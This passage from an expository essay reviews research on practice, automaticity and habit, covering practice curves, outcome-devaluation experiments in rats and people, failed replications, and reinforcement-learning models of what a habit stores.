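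In their best-known experiment, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new people with consistent mapping and then swapped the targets and distractors. Two of them looked for consonants from the first half of the alphabet among consonants from the second half, and the other two did the opposite. Over the first 1,500 trials, the share of targets they detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%. The participants said they stopped rehearsing the memorised letters after about 600 trials. They then did another 600 trials with faster displays.

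Then the letters participants had been looking for became the ones to ignore, and the displays went back to their original speed. Everyone knew about the change, but detection fell well below their level as beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90% after the reversal, compared with about 900 originally.

Shiffrin and Schneider repeated the reversal using digits and consonants, which everybody can tell apart, with people who had already done about 20,000 trials of various kinds. On trials with two targets, the estimated rate at which they detected both fell from about 80% to about 20%, and it hardly recovered over the next 12 blocks of 132 trials. They had expected the reversal to make no difference, and were startled and even dismayed.

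People did worse than beginners, which starting again from scratch would not explain. Shiffrin and Schneider proposed that training had made the old targets attract attention, so they now distracted people from the letters they were trying to find. In a further experiment, the researchers put a former target in a part of the display that people had been told to ignore. People were still much more likely to miss a real target that appeared at the same moment.

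On this account, training does not store the goal. The letter attracts attention whether or not the person is looking for it, and Shiffrin and Schneider assume that the person can no longer prevent it. This is a limited loss of goal control. The participants' attention went to the old letters, but they had not come to want those letters, and their deliberate efforts and answers still served the new goal.

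Logan doubts that trained attention matters much outside visual search, since someone doing arithmetic doesn't have to pick the problem out from distractors. Driving is closer to visual search. A red traffic light has meant the same thing on every journey Ruth has made, so it is a good example of consistent mapping outside the laboratory.

### The practice curve

People improve quickly when they start practising and more slowly later on, in tasks as different as rolling cigars and proving theorems. For a long time, psychologists described this with a formula known as the *power law of practice*:

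> RT = a + b × N⁻ᶜ

RT is the time a person takes on attempt N. The constant a is the time they would approach with unlimited practice, b is how much longer than a their first attempt takes, and c determines how quickly they improve.

Logan's results for true alphabet problems with the number 2, such as A + 2 = C, gave a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. On the first attempt N is 1, so the formula gives 384 + 2,052 = 2,436 milliseconds. On the second, 2 to the power of −0.317 is about 0.80, which gives 384 + 0.80 × 2,052, or about 2,031. Continuing to double the number of attempts gives these times:

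| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (milliseconds) | 2,436 | 2,031 | 1,706 | 1,445 | 1,236 | 1,068 | 933 |

The second attempt is about 400 milliseconds faster than the first, but getting from 1,068 to 933 milliseconds takes another 32 attempts. Each doubling of the number of attempts removes about a fifth of the time the person could still save.

An *exponential* curve also flattens, but it falls by the same proportion with each attempt rather than with each doubling of practice. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) found that exponential curves fit individual learners better than power curves. Many of the earlier results were averages over several people, and averaging can change the shape of a curve.

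Suppose two learners each start 1,000 milliseconds slower than they will eventually be. One loses half of the remaining excess in every session and the other loses a tenth, so both follow exact exponential curves. Their average excess falls from 1,000 milliseconds to 700, then 530, 427 and 359, which is a drop of 30% in the first session, then 24%, 19% and 16%. These shrinking percentages resemble a power curve, although each learner's own percentage stays constant. They shrink because the fast learner soon has little left to gain, so the average increasingly depends on the slow learner.

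Even if everyone did follow a power curve, we could not tell from that what they were learning, because several theories predict such a curve. Logan's list includes chunking, his own theory, and Anderson's combination of merging and strengthening rules. The curve also follows from Crossman's much older proposal that workers try out the methods they already know and gradually settle on the fastest. Logan's theory also predicts that a person's times will become less variable at the same rate as they become faster (with the same value of c). His data fit this prediction well, which supports his theory but doesn't count against the others, because they made no prediction about variability.

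Logan derives a power curve from the race between one person's memories, so the exponential result for individuals counts against that derivation. The result is less of a problem for Anderson's formula for composition, in which a fixed proportion of the steps remains after each round. That formula would itself give an exponential curve if every attempt brought one round of merging.

Smooth curves of either kind can also hide a change of method. In Logan's own experiment, people suddenly began to improve faster on the problems with the number 5 after about 24 attempts, which no theory of the time predicted. Several of them said they had set out to memorise these problems because they were the hardest.

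The psychologist Rickard found something similar in two experiments on made-up arithmetic, published in 1997. By about the sixtieth attempt at each problem, people had switched completely from calculating the answer to remembering it. A power curve did not fit their solution times overall, but it did fit the times for each method separately. Rickard takes this as evidence against Logan's theory and for one in which each method has its own curve. The result also agrees with the sudden drops in solution time that Tenison and Anderson later found between phases of learning.

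Some irregularities may not come from learning. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) tracked the learning of a simple assembly task over a relatively long period and found slumps and breakthroughs that the power law does not capture. It attributes one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill level and their work surroundings.

Response times can therefore rule out a theory that predicts the wrong shape, but they rarely show which theory is right. Changing the task after training is usually more informative, as Logan did with new letters and Shiffrin and Schneider did by swapping the targets. The same applies to goals, because Ruth might get steadily faster at taking the turning for her sister's road whether or not she would still take it when her sister was away.

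### Whether reasoning becomes automatic

Chase and Simon thought that practice could replace slow deduction with fast, unconscious perception, as well as speed up movement. In their view, a chess master who says that he "sees" the right move is describing his experience accurately. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the players had to remember positions, not choose moves.

Alphabet arithmetic is better evidence. People who had practised E + 5 = J no longer counted from E to J, which is a short chain of reasoning. But they had only learned particular answers, and had to count again when the letters changed. Stronger evidence would be people learning the logic of a type of problem and then solving new examples correctly without stopping to think.

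Researchers can test this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The traditional explanation is that people who answer correctly think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves.

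Boissin, De Neys and colleagues explained the logic of such problems to people and then asked for two answers to each one. People gave the first answer under time pressure while keeping something else in mind, which left little opportunity to reason, and the second after time to think. Those who had received the explanation often got the first answer right, so they had apparently acquired a correct intuition and not just become better at correcting a wrong one.

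This training differs from the others in this section because it used a brief explanation instead of hundreds or thousands of trials. It is also less clear what people learned. They may have learned to apply the logic at once, or they may have picked up a shortcut, such as subtracting the extra dollar from the total and halving what is left. Both give 5 cents, but a person with only the shortcut might go wrong if the bat simply cost a dollar, when the obvious answer of 10 cents would be correct. In either case, people keep the goal of getting the right answer but change how they reach it.

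Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, apply a similar idea to social behaviour. They distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, which people follow through deliberate reasoning, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People learn implicit norms from experience, which the brain consolidates into a network that completes familiar patterns automatically, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, the person answers the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?"

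This is a theoretical proposal, and its main evidence is that it can explain known features of social norms, such as how well people follow them while distracted. It is more radical about goals than any of the accounts of practice. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives influence people, but they propose that preferences develop out of the same patterns as everything else, rather than assuming that people start with a fixed set and act to satisfy it. On this view, someone who lowers her voice in a library may be doing what people do in libraries, without any separate goal.

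## How habit differs from skill, and how it is tested

Outcome devaluation, the laboratory test for habit, makes an action's result worthless and checks whether the action continues. The same reasoning applies to a woman who lowers her voice in a library. She may want to avoid disturbing other readers, or she may do it out of habit, and her behavior looks the same in both cases. If she still whispers when she knows the building is empty, her quietness is probably a habit, whereas talking normally would show that it depended on its purpose.

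### Habit, skill and frequency

Outside the laboratory, people use the word "habit" more loosely, for almost anything they do regularly. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, mention people who go to the gym every morning before work. Such a person may go because she wants to be fit, and she doesn't start a workout every time she walks past the building. Researchers who study these routines mostly use questionnaires and rarely check whether people would carry on after they stopped wanting to. William James gave a better example of a habit in the strict sense: an absent-minded person who went upstairs to change for dinner, kept undressing, and ended up in bed.

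A skill is an acquired ability to achieve the goal of a task. According to Du and colleagues, skilled people move precisely, choose good actions, and choose them quickly. Ruth, the driver from the earlier examples, keeps the car in the middle of its lane and picks a safe gap in the traffic before it closes. Habits require none of this, and people can form a clumsy habit as easily as a graceful one. Most skills also need some flexibility, since a musician who could play a piece at only one speed wouldn't seem very skilled.

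Ruth's driving is a skill, and taking the same road every morning may be a habit, but repetition alone doesn't make it one. If she takes that road only when she wants to get to the office, doing so is a goal-directed action that she repeats often. Her wrong turn on a Sunday is better evidence of a habit.

### How outcome devaluation works

Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams developed the test with rats at Cambridge. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, describe two experiments with the same basic steps:

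1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive a second kind of food that arrives whatever they do.
2. The experimenters give half of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the other half an aversion to the free food. They do this away from the lever, typically by making a rat ill after it has eaten.
3. The rats return to the lever and can press it as much as they like, but no food arrives.

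Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Every rat had acquired an aversion to one of the two foods, so a general upset can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. To press less, a rat had to know that the lever produced that particular food and take into account that it no longer wanted that food. Adams and Dickinson therefore had evidence that a rat's lever pressing can be goal-directed, which many earlier psychologists had doubted.

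The lever delivers no food in the third step because the rat could otherwise press it, taste the food it dislikes, and learn during the test to stop. Even a pure habit could weaken in that way. Without food, the two groups can differ only because of what they already knew when the test began.

Without the food, all the rats eventually stop pressing, so experimenters have to compare the groups early in the test.

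### How much training rats need

In a second study, published in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after Adams devalued it, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses pressed just as much as rats whose food had not been devalued (summarised in Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011, *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*). *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, which presents a model of reward learning, replots similar data from a later study that compared 120 rewards with 360. There too, the effect of devaluation at the start of the test depended on the amount of training.

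These results are the main reason to think that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. Later animal studies have confirmed that this can happen, but the number of repetitions matters less than the conditions under which the animal practises.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments from Bouton's laboratory in which rats could press a lever for food, but earned it only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the food had become disgusting, so they had not formed a habit. Without a tone, rats can form one after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton's group noticed that the rats had been earning food in only about half of the tones. When the group arranged for at least one reward in every tone, the rats did form a habit, even though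 they earned no more rewards in total than rats that went unrewarded in half of the tones.

Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result is fully predictable. That fits Ruth's commute, which always ends at the office. But it doesn't explain all of his data, because when the signal was the lever sliding into the cage, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was certain.

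Rats that can choose between two actions with different rewards tend to stay goal-directed, however long they train. Klossek and colleagues tested this idea on 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of two butterflies on a screen to watch clips from two cartoons, one for each butterfly. Half of the children could always choose between the butterflies, while the other half saw one at a time. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by playing three of its clips five times over. For the next minute, both butterflies were on the screen, but touching them played no clips.

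Children who had been able to choose during training now preferred the butterfly linked to the cartoon they weren't bored with, while children who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference. Both groups had trained for only about six minutes and watched about 20 clips, so the second group is very unlikely to have practised long enough to lose a goal they started with.

Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found a similar problem in rats. Devaluation reduced lever pressing midway through training, but not early or late. An animal that hasn't yet learned what a lever produces will ignore devaluation, just as an overtrained one does. A single test after long training therefore isn't enough to show that practice produced a habit. The experimenter also needs a group with less training that presses less after devaluation.

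### The same test with people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues adapted the rat procedure for people in 2009. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, in which 31 people pressed keys for snacks while lying in a brain scanner. Two abstract patterns on the screen each showed that a different snack was available. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant, and pressed the keys again in a test without rewards. The people who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were full of, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

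For years, Tricomi's experiment was the only one to show that extended training makes people's behaviour habitual. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. From the size of Tricomi's effect, they calculated that 16 people in total would be enough to detect it again. Their experiments either had at least 24 people in each group or gave the same people both short and extended training.

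| What people did | How the result lost its value | People | Training compared | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | Experimenters disconnected one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Pressing fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and 2 for the other, with no reliable effect of training |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Pressing fell by 79 points for the removed earpiece and rose by 1 for the other, with no consistent effect of training |
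| Pressed keys to collect pictures of coins | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal, in the same people | People did almost equally well with both |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips (New York) | People ate their fill of one snack | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Both groups favoured the other snack, by 0.66 presses per second after one day and 0.84 after three |
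| Pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn (Amsterdam) | People ate their fill of one snack | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Both groups favoured the other snack, by 1.41 presses per second after one day and 1.39 after three |

The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's procedure, but without the scanner. In New York, people in the three-day group had pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average, compared with about 1,900 in the one-day group, and they were no less sensitive to being full. For each of the last three experiments in the table, the data were about four times as likely if the length of training made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence against an effect. The results of the two pedal experiments were less clear. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials seemed less flexible than people with four, but those with 96 trials did not, which is hard to reconcile with a habit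 that grows with practice.

De Wit and colleagues mention several possible explanations. Three days may be too short, since people in one diary study took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, and some took 254. They had also reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack, whereas Tricomi gave that instruction only on the first day. Finally, the training may have created habits that healthy people could easily override in a quiet laboratory.

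Four laboratories then together repeated Tricomi's experiment with 306 people, after registering their plan in advance. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports no effect of training length at any site. But 212 of the 306 people hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, including 68% of those with moderate training and 71% of those with extensive training. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may produce habits so quickly that most people already have one after a single day, leaving nothing for further training to change.

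They also looked for individual differences, using questionnaires completed by 199 participants. Among those who reported little anxiety and worry, longer training seemed to make pressing more habitual. Those who reported high levels were insensitive to devaluation from the start. Because anxious people tend to avoid brain scanners, Pool and colleagues thought that Tricomi might have tested an unusually calm group. The analysis was exploratory and used only part of the sample, so it needed a separate test.

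Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, tested 123 people in a scanner, about four times as many as Tricomi did. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. They too found no effect of training length. Their result doesn't rule out a role for anxiety, but it makes the scanner a poor explanation for why Tricomi found an effect and others didn't.

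*Habits Need Time* suggests that many people kept pressing after one day of training because the devaluation hadn't worked on them. Someone who has eaten a bowl of M&Ms may still want a few more, or may have stopped eating out of politeness. The experiment therefore used the same task with money, which is easier to make worthless. Most people stopped responding for the worthless reward, and the length of training still made no difference. In the earlier data sets, too, the people who looked most habitual were those for whom devaluation had worked least well. Pool and colleagues had checked that people liked the snack less on average, but the average can fall a long way while many people still want some.

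I find this explanation more convincing than instant habits, but it doesn't help anyone who expects training to produce habits.

 Without the supposedly instant habits, the human record contains even less sign that practice had taken control away from people's goals.

A different kind of test has also failed to detect habits in people. *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which people trained for three days, practising one response four times as often as another. The reward then remained as attractive as before, but responding now prevented it instead of producing it. People were no more likely to persist with the response they had practised more.

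In five pilot experiments with 177 people, *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* compared short and extended training on a button-pressing game that people played on their phones outside the laboratory. People with extended training were better at doing a second task at the same time, but they were no less sensitive to devaluation.

Other experiments also show that a response can become more automatic and still depend on a goal. In Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, people collected ice creams from some passing vehicles and left others alone. When some ice creams changed in value, old responses interfered, which suggests that people had formed habits. Longer training made the responses feel more automatic but not harder to change. Moors's advice to specify which feature of automaticity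 one means is useful here, because practice clearly reduced effort in these studies without reducing control to the same degree.

Repetition has some effect of its own. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people chose an option separately from how rewarding it was. People who had chosen an option more often in training showed a stronger habit of choosing it later. But when they compared six laboratory measures of habit, Nebe and colleagues found no evidence that the measures overlapped, or that any of them matched the habits people reported in daily life. Failing to find a habit with one test therefore can't rule out every kind of habit.

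### Old responses under time pressure

People in these experiments usually had time to think before they responded. Du and colleagues point out that when people have practised one response thousands of times and then have to switch to another, they make mistakes only about 5% of the time but respond more slowly. They may be giving themselves time to replace the old response.

Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 22 people, who learned to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Each person learned two different sets of symbols. They practised one set for 4,000 trials over four days, and their responses became about 80 milliseconds faster. They practised the other set only until they knew which key went with which symbol. Half of the people did the long training first.

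The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the four symbols. People learned the new arrangement at their own pace, until they had responded correctly to each symbol five times in a row. They needed 44 trials on average after four days of practice (4,000 trials) and 40 after minimal practice. This difference is not reliable, so by this measure the longer practice had not formed a habit.

Next, the experimenters controlled how much time people had to prepare. People heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people guessed, pressing each key about a quarter of the time. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, people who had practised for four days often pressed the old key, although they knew it was now wrong. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one.

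After minimal practice, people never pressed the old key more often than chance. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after long training than after minimal practice. General familiarity with the task can't explain this difference, because some people did the minimal condition after four days of practice with other symbols, and they didn't revert to the old key either.

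Hardwick and colleagues explain the result with a model in which seeing a symbol prepares a response without immediately triggering it. The practised response is ready first, and the response that fits the current instructions replaces it once that is ready too. The person makes whichever response is ready when they have to move.

Suppose that at a certain moment the old response is ready on 80% of trials and the new one on 40%. (These numbers are invented.) If the two are independent, the old response is ready and the new one isn't on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of trials. On another 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, neither is ready and the person guesses, hitting the old key a quarter of the time. That adds 3%, for a total of 51% of trials on which the person presses the old key. A few hundred milliseconds later the new response is nearly always ready, and the mistakes almost disappear.

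After four days of practice, this model fitted better than one without a habit for 17 of the 22 people. After minimal practice, the model without a habit fitted better for 21 of them. In a further experiment, in which some people practised for up to 20 days, more practice made the old response ready sooner, so there was a longer period in which people could make it by mistake.

The experiment gives good evidence that practice creates habits in people, and a plausible reason why so many other studies didn't detect them. It doesn't fully explain those studies, because participants in De Wit and colleagues' coin task had only a second for each response and still showed no effect of training. A second may have been long enough, however, for the new response to replace the habitual one.

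It also differed from a devaluation test, because people wanted to press the correct key throughout and only the correct key changed. The old response was therefore an outdated means, like Ruth's reach for the gear lever in a hired car. For a fraction of a second, her reach was also outside her control, in the sense that what she knew and wanted couldn't yet affect which way her hand went. If she has time to think before changing gear, she will probably use the correct hand.

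### Habits inside a skill

Du and colleagues think that a person makes many small decisions between seeing something and acting on it, and that any of these can become a habit while the others stay flexible. They therefore think researchers have been wrong to ask whether a whole behaviour is habitual. A footballer may be inventive about where to pass but always kick with the same foot. Someone getting coffee for a friend may think carefully about which café to go to, then add milk out of habit even though the friend can't drink it.

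Studies of people and animals provide some evidence for this. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people who had practised a movement kept to its usual direction or speed, or to the order and tempo of a sequence, when they no longer had reason to. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* reports that, after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a food that had lost its value, but licked less and checked the food tray less. By these measures, their pressing was habitual, while their attempts to collect the food still depended on what it was worth.

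This view helps explain how skill and habit fit together. Ruth can't think about her feet, her mirrors and the route all at once, so she needs to do some parts of driving without deliberation, but those parts are then harder to change. Du and colleagues describe deliberate practice, the effortful kind that experts use to improve, as repeatedly breaking such habits and replacing them with better ones.

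Du and colleagues also propose that, for any one of these smaller decisions, being automatic and being habitual are the same thing. This is harder to accept, because people with extended training on their phones could do the task with less attention, yet were no less sensitive to devaluation than people with short training. Du and colleagues could reply that the movement had become automatic while the decision to respond had not. That is possible, but testing it would require an experiment that measures the two separately.

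### Pressing without wanting

Devaluation tests rest on the assumption that practice has not changed what someone wants, even if they fail the test. A rat that keeps pressing out of habit would refuse the food if someone offered it, as Bouton points out. In de Wit and colleagues' snack experiments, people who had trained for three days reported losing as much of their appetite for the devalued snack as people who had trained for one. If they had kept pressing anyway, the gap between what they wanted and what they did would have been the evidence of habit, or loss of goal control in the terms used here.

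Even that conclusion depends on ruling out other reasons for persisting. In one field experiment, people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. This looks like a habit triggered by the cinema, but Du and colleagues suggest that people may also have wanted the full cinema experience, which includes popcorn whether or not it tastes good. A person may also keep responding because they misunderstood the instructions or because their goal-directed control is weak. De Wit and colleagues doubt that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unusually strong habits, and favour weak control as the explanation for their poor results on these tests.

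A change in the rat's final goal could produce the same result. Some researchers have suggested that rats come to value pressing the lever for its own sake. Such a rat would keep pressing after the food had lost its value, and the experimenter would record a habit even though the rat was pressing because it wanted to. To tell a habit from a changed goal, the experimenter would need to devalue the pressing itself or test whether the rat would give up something else for the chance to press.

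## What a habit stores

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse is relying on something left over from its training, and so is Ruth when she turns towards the office on a Sunday. Researchers who build computer models of habit disagree about what that is. It may be a record of how rewarding the action used to be, just a tendency to repeat it, or a sequence of actions that runs to the end once started. Each of these would stop matching a person's goals at a different point.

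### A stored value for each action

Most of the models come from reinforcement learning, the study of how any system, living or artificial, can learn to choose actions that earn reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) places two methods at opposite ends of a range. A *planner* uses knowledge of the world to work out where each action would lead and how good that outcome would be now. The other method stores one number per action, based on how that action has turned out before, and looks it up when needed. Storing the result of a frequent computation for reuse is called *caching*, after the fast memory that computers use for this purpose.

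Adams and Dickinson's rats could evidently plan in this sense, and Dolan and Dayan describe another case. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. Experimenters later deprived both groups of salt. The rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than the others, although the lever no longer produced anything. The salt had been irrelevant to them when they were thirsty, so a record of past satisfaction would not explain the difference.

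A cached value, which the literature calls "model-free" because it needs no model of the world, changes only with experience. The usual rule is:

> new V = V + rate × (reward − V)

V is the stored value of the action, and the rate determines how far one experience moves it. Suppose Ruth's office has a coffee machine, a cup of coffee is worth 1 to her, the rate is 0.1, and V starts at 0. Each cup closes a tenth of the remaining gap between V and 1, so V is 0.1 after the first cup, 0.19 after the second, and about 0.96 after 30.

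Then a stomach bug puts her off coffee. If she plans, she knows that the button produces coffee and that she doesn't want any, so her estimate of the value of pressing it drops to 0 before she touches the machine. The stored value is still 0.96, because a single number contains no information about coffee. It falls only if she presses the button and gets a cup that is worthless to her. Each time, it loses a tenth of its current value, falling first to 0.86 and then to 0.78. It is still 0.51 after six cups and drops below 0.5 after the seventh.

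A cached value summarizes how well an action has worked in the past, so it takes little computation to use but is slow to change. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) gives the example of someone who has promised to buy toilet paper on the way home from work. The usual route has a high cached value because it has worked many times before, but that value doesn't reflect the new errand. To get to the shop, the person has to recall the new goal and plan a different route.

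Real habits don't always fade as gradually as the formula suggests. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that heavily trained rats ignore devaluation only while the lever delivers nothing. If it delivers the food they now dislike, they stop about as quickly as rats with modest training. Damage to the brain network behind goal-directed control weakens this effect, and the rats keep pressing. Tasting the food therefore seems to end the habit mainly by restoring goal-directed control. A model in which habit strength only declines slowly would not capture this.

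### Repetition without value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that a habit stores no value at all. In their view, people form habits simply by repeating an action in the same situation. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, uses a rule of this kind:

> new H = H + rate × (1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a situation and an action, and it grows whenever the person takes that action there. The formula is the same as before, except that a fixed 1 has replaced the reward. With the same rate of 0.1, H also reaches 0.96 after 30 cups of coffee. What follows is different, if Ruth keeps pressing the button after she has gone off coffee:

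| | Planner's estimate | Stored value (V) | Strength of repetition (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 cups she wanted | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Just after she goes off coffee | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| After 1 unwanted cup | 0 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| After 7 unwanted cups | 0 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| After 30 unwanted cups | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Each unwanted cup lowers the stored value but slightly strengthens the value-free habit. To break that habit, she has to do something else. If she starts pressing the button for tea, the link to that button reaches only 0.52 after seven cups, and it takes 30 cups to match the strength the coffee habit had reached. The size of the reward also affects only the stored value. If coffee had been worth 0.2 to her from the start, V would have levelled off near 0.2, while H would still have reached 0.96.

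An ordinary outcome devaluation test can't distinguish these accounts. No food arrives during the test, so a rat guided by either V or H has no reason to press less for the food it has come to dislike than for another. Experimenters have to vary reward and repetition separately, as Nebe and colleagues did.

Collingwood (2025), in a thesis on how the brain selects actions, notes that experimenters have long defined a habit as a response that no longer depends on reward, while most computer models of habit have learned from errors in predicting reward. Value-free models remove this mismatch, but that alone is not evidence that people's habits work this way.

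Collins has more direct evidence, from seven data sets covering 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In most of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture (a cat, a cow, an elephant). A block contained two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times.

Every picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could look at which mistakes people made. Someone who has already tried one wrong key for the cow should avoid it and, if she makes another mistake, press the other wrong key. People did this when they had few pictures to learn. In four of the five data sets that tested six pictures, people learning that many no longer avoided the wrong key they had pressed more often. Late in learning, two groups even tended to press it again.

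Cached values don't predict this, because a wrong answer should lower the value of the key that was pressed. The model that fitted best combined two processes. Working memory learns at once from right and wrong answers but holds little and forgets quickly, while a slower process strengthens whichever key the person pressed, correct or not. The slow process can't learn the task on its own. But if working memory leads people to press the right key more often than the others, the slow process comes to favour that key too. In simulations, the result looked much like learning from reward, which may be why earlier researchers thought it was.

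*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* provides similar evidence, using programs that an AI system found to predict people's choices. People chose repeatedly between four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points. The best program seemed to adjust the value of the chosen key gradually, but it worked as well if it replaced the old value with the latest reward, as someone would who only remembered what happened last time. The values of the other keys did change gradually, so the formula for V still applies in part.

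Collins's experiments show how people learn in their first dozen attempts, whereas Ruth has been driving for years. Collins also found that a model with all three processes (working memory, repetition and stored value) could reproduce the pattern of errors, though it fitted the data less well overall. Her results make value-free repetition a serious candidate, but they don't show that people never store values.

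### A teaching signal for repetition

Both formulas contain a prediction error in brackets. In the first, reward − V is how much better the result was than expected. In the second, 1 − H is how unexpected the action was, given the situation. Neuroscientists have long linked the first kind of error to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal in mice that behaves like the second kind.

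Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and go left or right for a reward depending on the sound. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, as the mice moved to one side. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, because the movement was then harder to predict. It did not change reliably when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. In another part of the striatum, dopamine followed reward in the usual way.

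They then used light to trigger extra dopamine in the tail as the mice chose. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after the same kind of sound. The extra dopamine didn't push them toward that choice on the trial when they received it, and they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. The dopamine apparently strengthened the link between sound and movement without feeling like a reward.

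A computer model helps to explain what such a system could be for. With value-free repetition alone, the simulated mouse kept choosing at random, because it had only random choices to repeat. With reward-based learning alone, it learned the task, and with both it learned faster. The reward-based system found the right answers, and the value-free system gradually took over. Results from real mice fitted this sequence. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum made no difference early in training, and had a consistent effect only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

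Under this account, a habit is left over from past goals. The mouse first went left because going left brought a reward, and it did so often enough that the sound alone came to prompt the movement. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that this makes useful responses stable, and mention associations in the corresponding part of the primate brain that lasted more than 100 days without reward. The model predicts that the same stability would keep a response going after its purpose had gone. The team's experiments examined how mice learn, not whether trained mice would keep responding for a reward they no longer wanted.

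Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. Dopamine activity during learning is therefore no longer good evidence that the animal is caching a value.

### Sequences launched as units

A third possibility is that people still choose according to their goals, but choose whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) imagine someone deciding between a restaurant on her side of the road and one on the other. If she prefers the one opposite, she starts a ready-made sequence of walking to the crossing point, looking left and crossing, without evaluating each step. When the sequence ends, she returns to making deliberate choices and looks at the menu.

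This resembles Anderson's compiled rule for dialling Mary's number, which also needs only the goal to start it. It also makes sense of William James's absent-minded man, who had a good reason to begin undressing. Once a habit of this kind starts, its steps follow whether or not each one helps. In a country where traffic comes from the right, the pedestrian will still look left first if that is how she learned the sequence, even though it doesn't help her.

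Dezfouli and Balleine tested the idea with a task that Daw and colleagues had introduced in 2011. Fifteen people each completed 270 trials. On each trial, they first pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines. One key led to the first machine 70% of the time and to the second 30% of the time, and the other key did the reverse. They then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine, which had either a 70% or a 20% chance of paying out. The payout chances changed now and then, so people had to keep learning.

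Unusual outcomes help show whether someone is planning or relying on a cached value. Suppose someone presses the left key, lands on the second machine, which that key rarely leads to, and wins. A planner would switch to the right key to return to that machine, because the right key usually leads there. Someone relying on a cached value would press left again, because left came before the win. People did some of each, and the standard explanation was that planning and cached values compete for control at every step.

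Sequences would explain the same first choices. If the person had pressed left and then right before winning, she might now repeat "left, right" as a unit. The accounts predict different second choices if she presses left again but gets the other machine. She should judge that machine on its own record if she chooses afresh at each step, but press right regardless if she is running a sequence.

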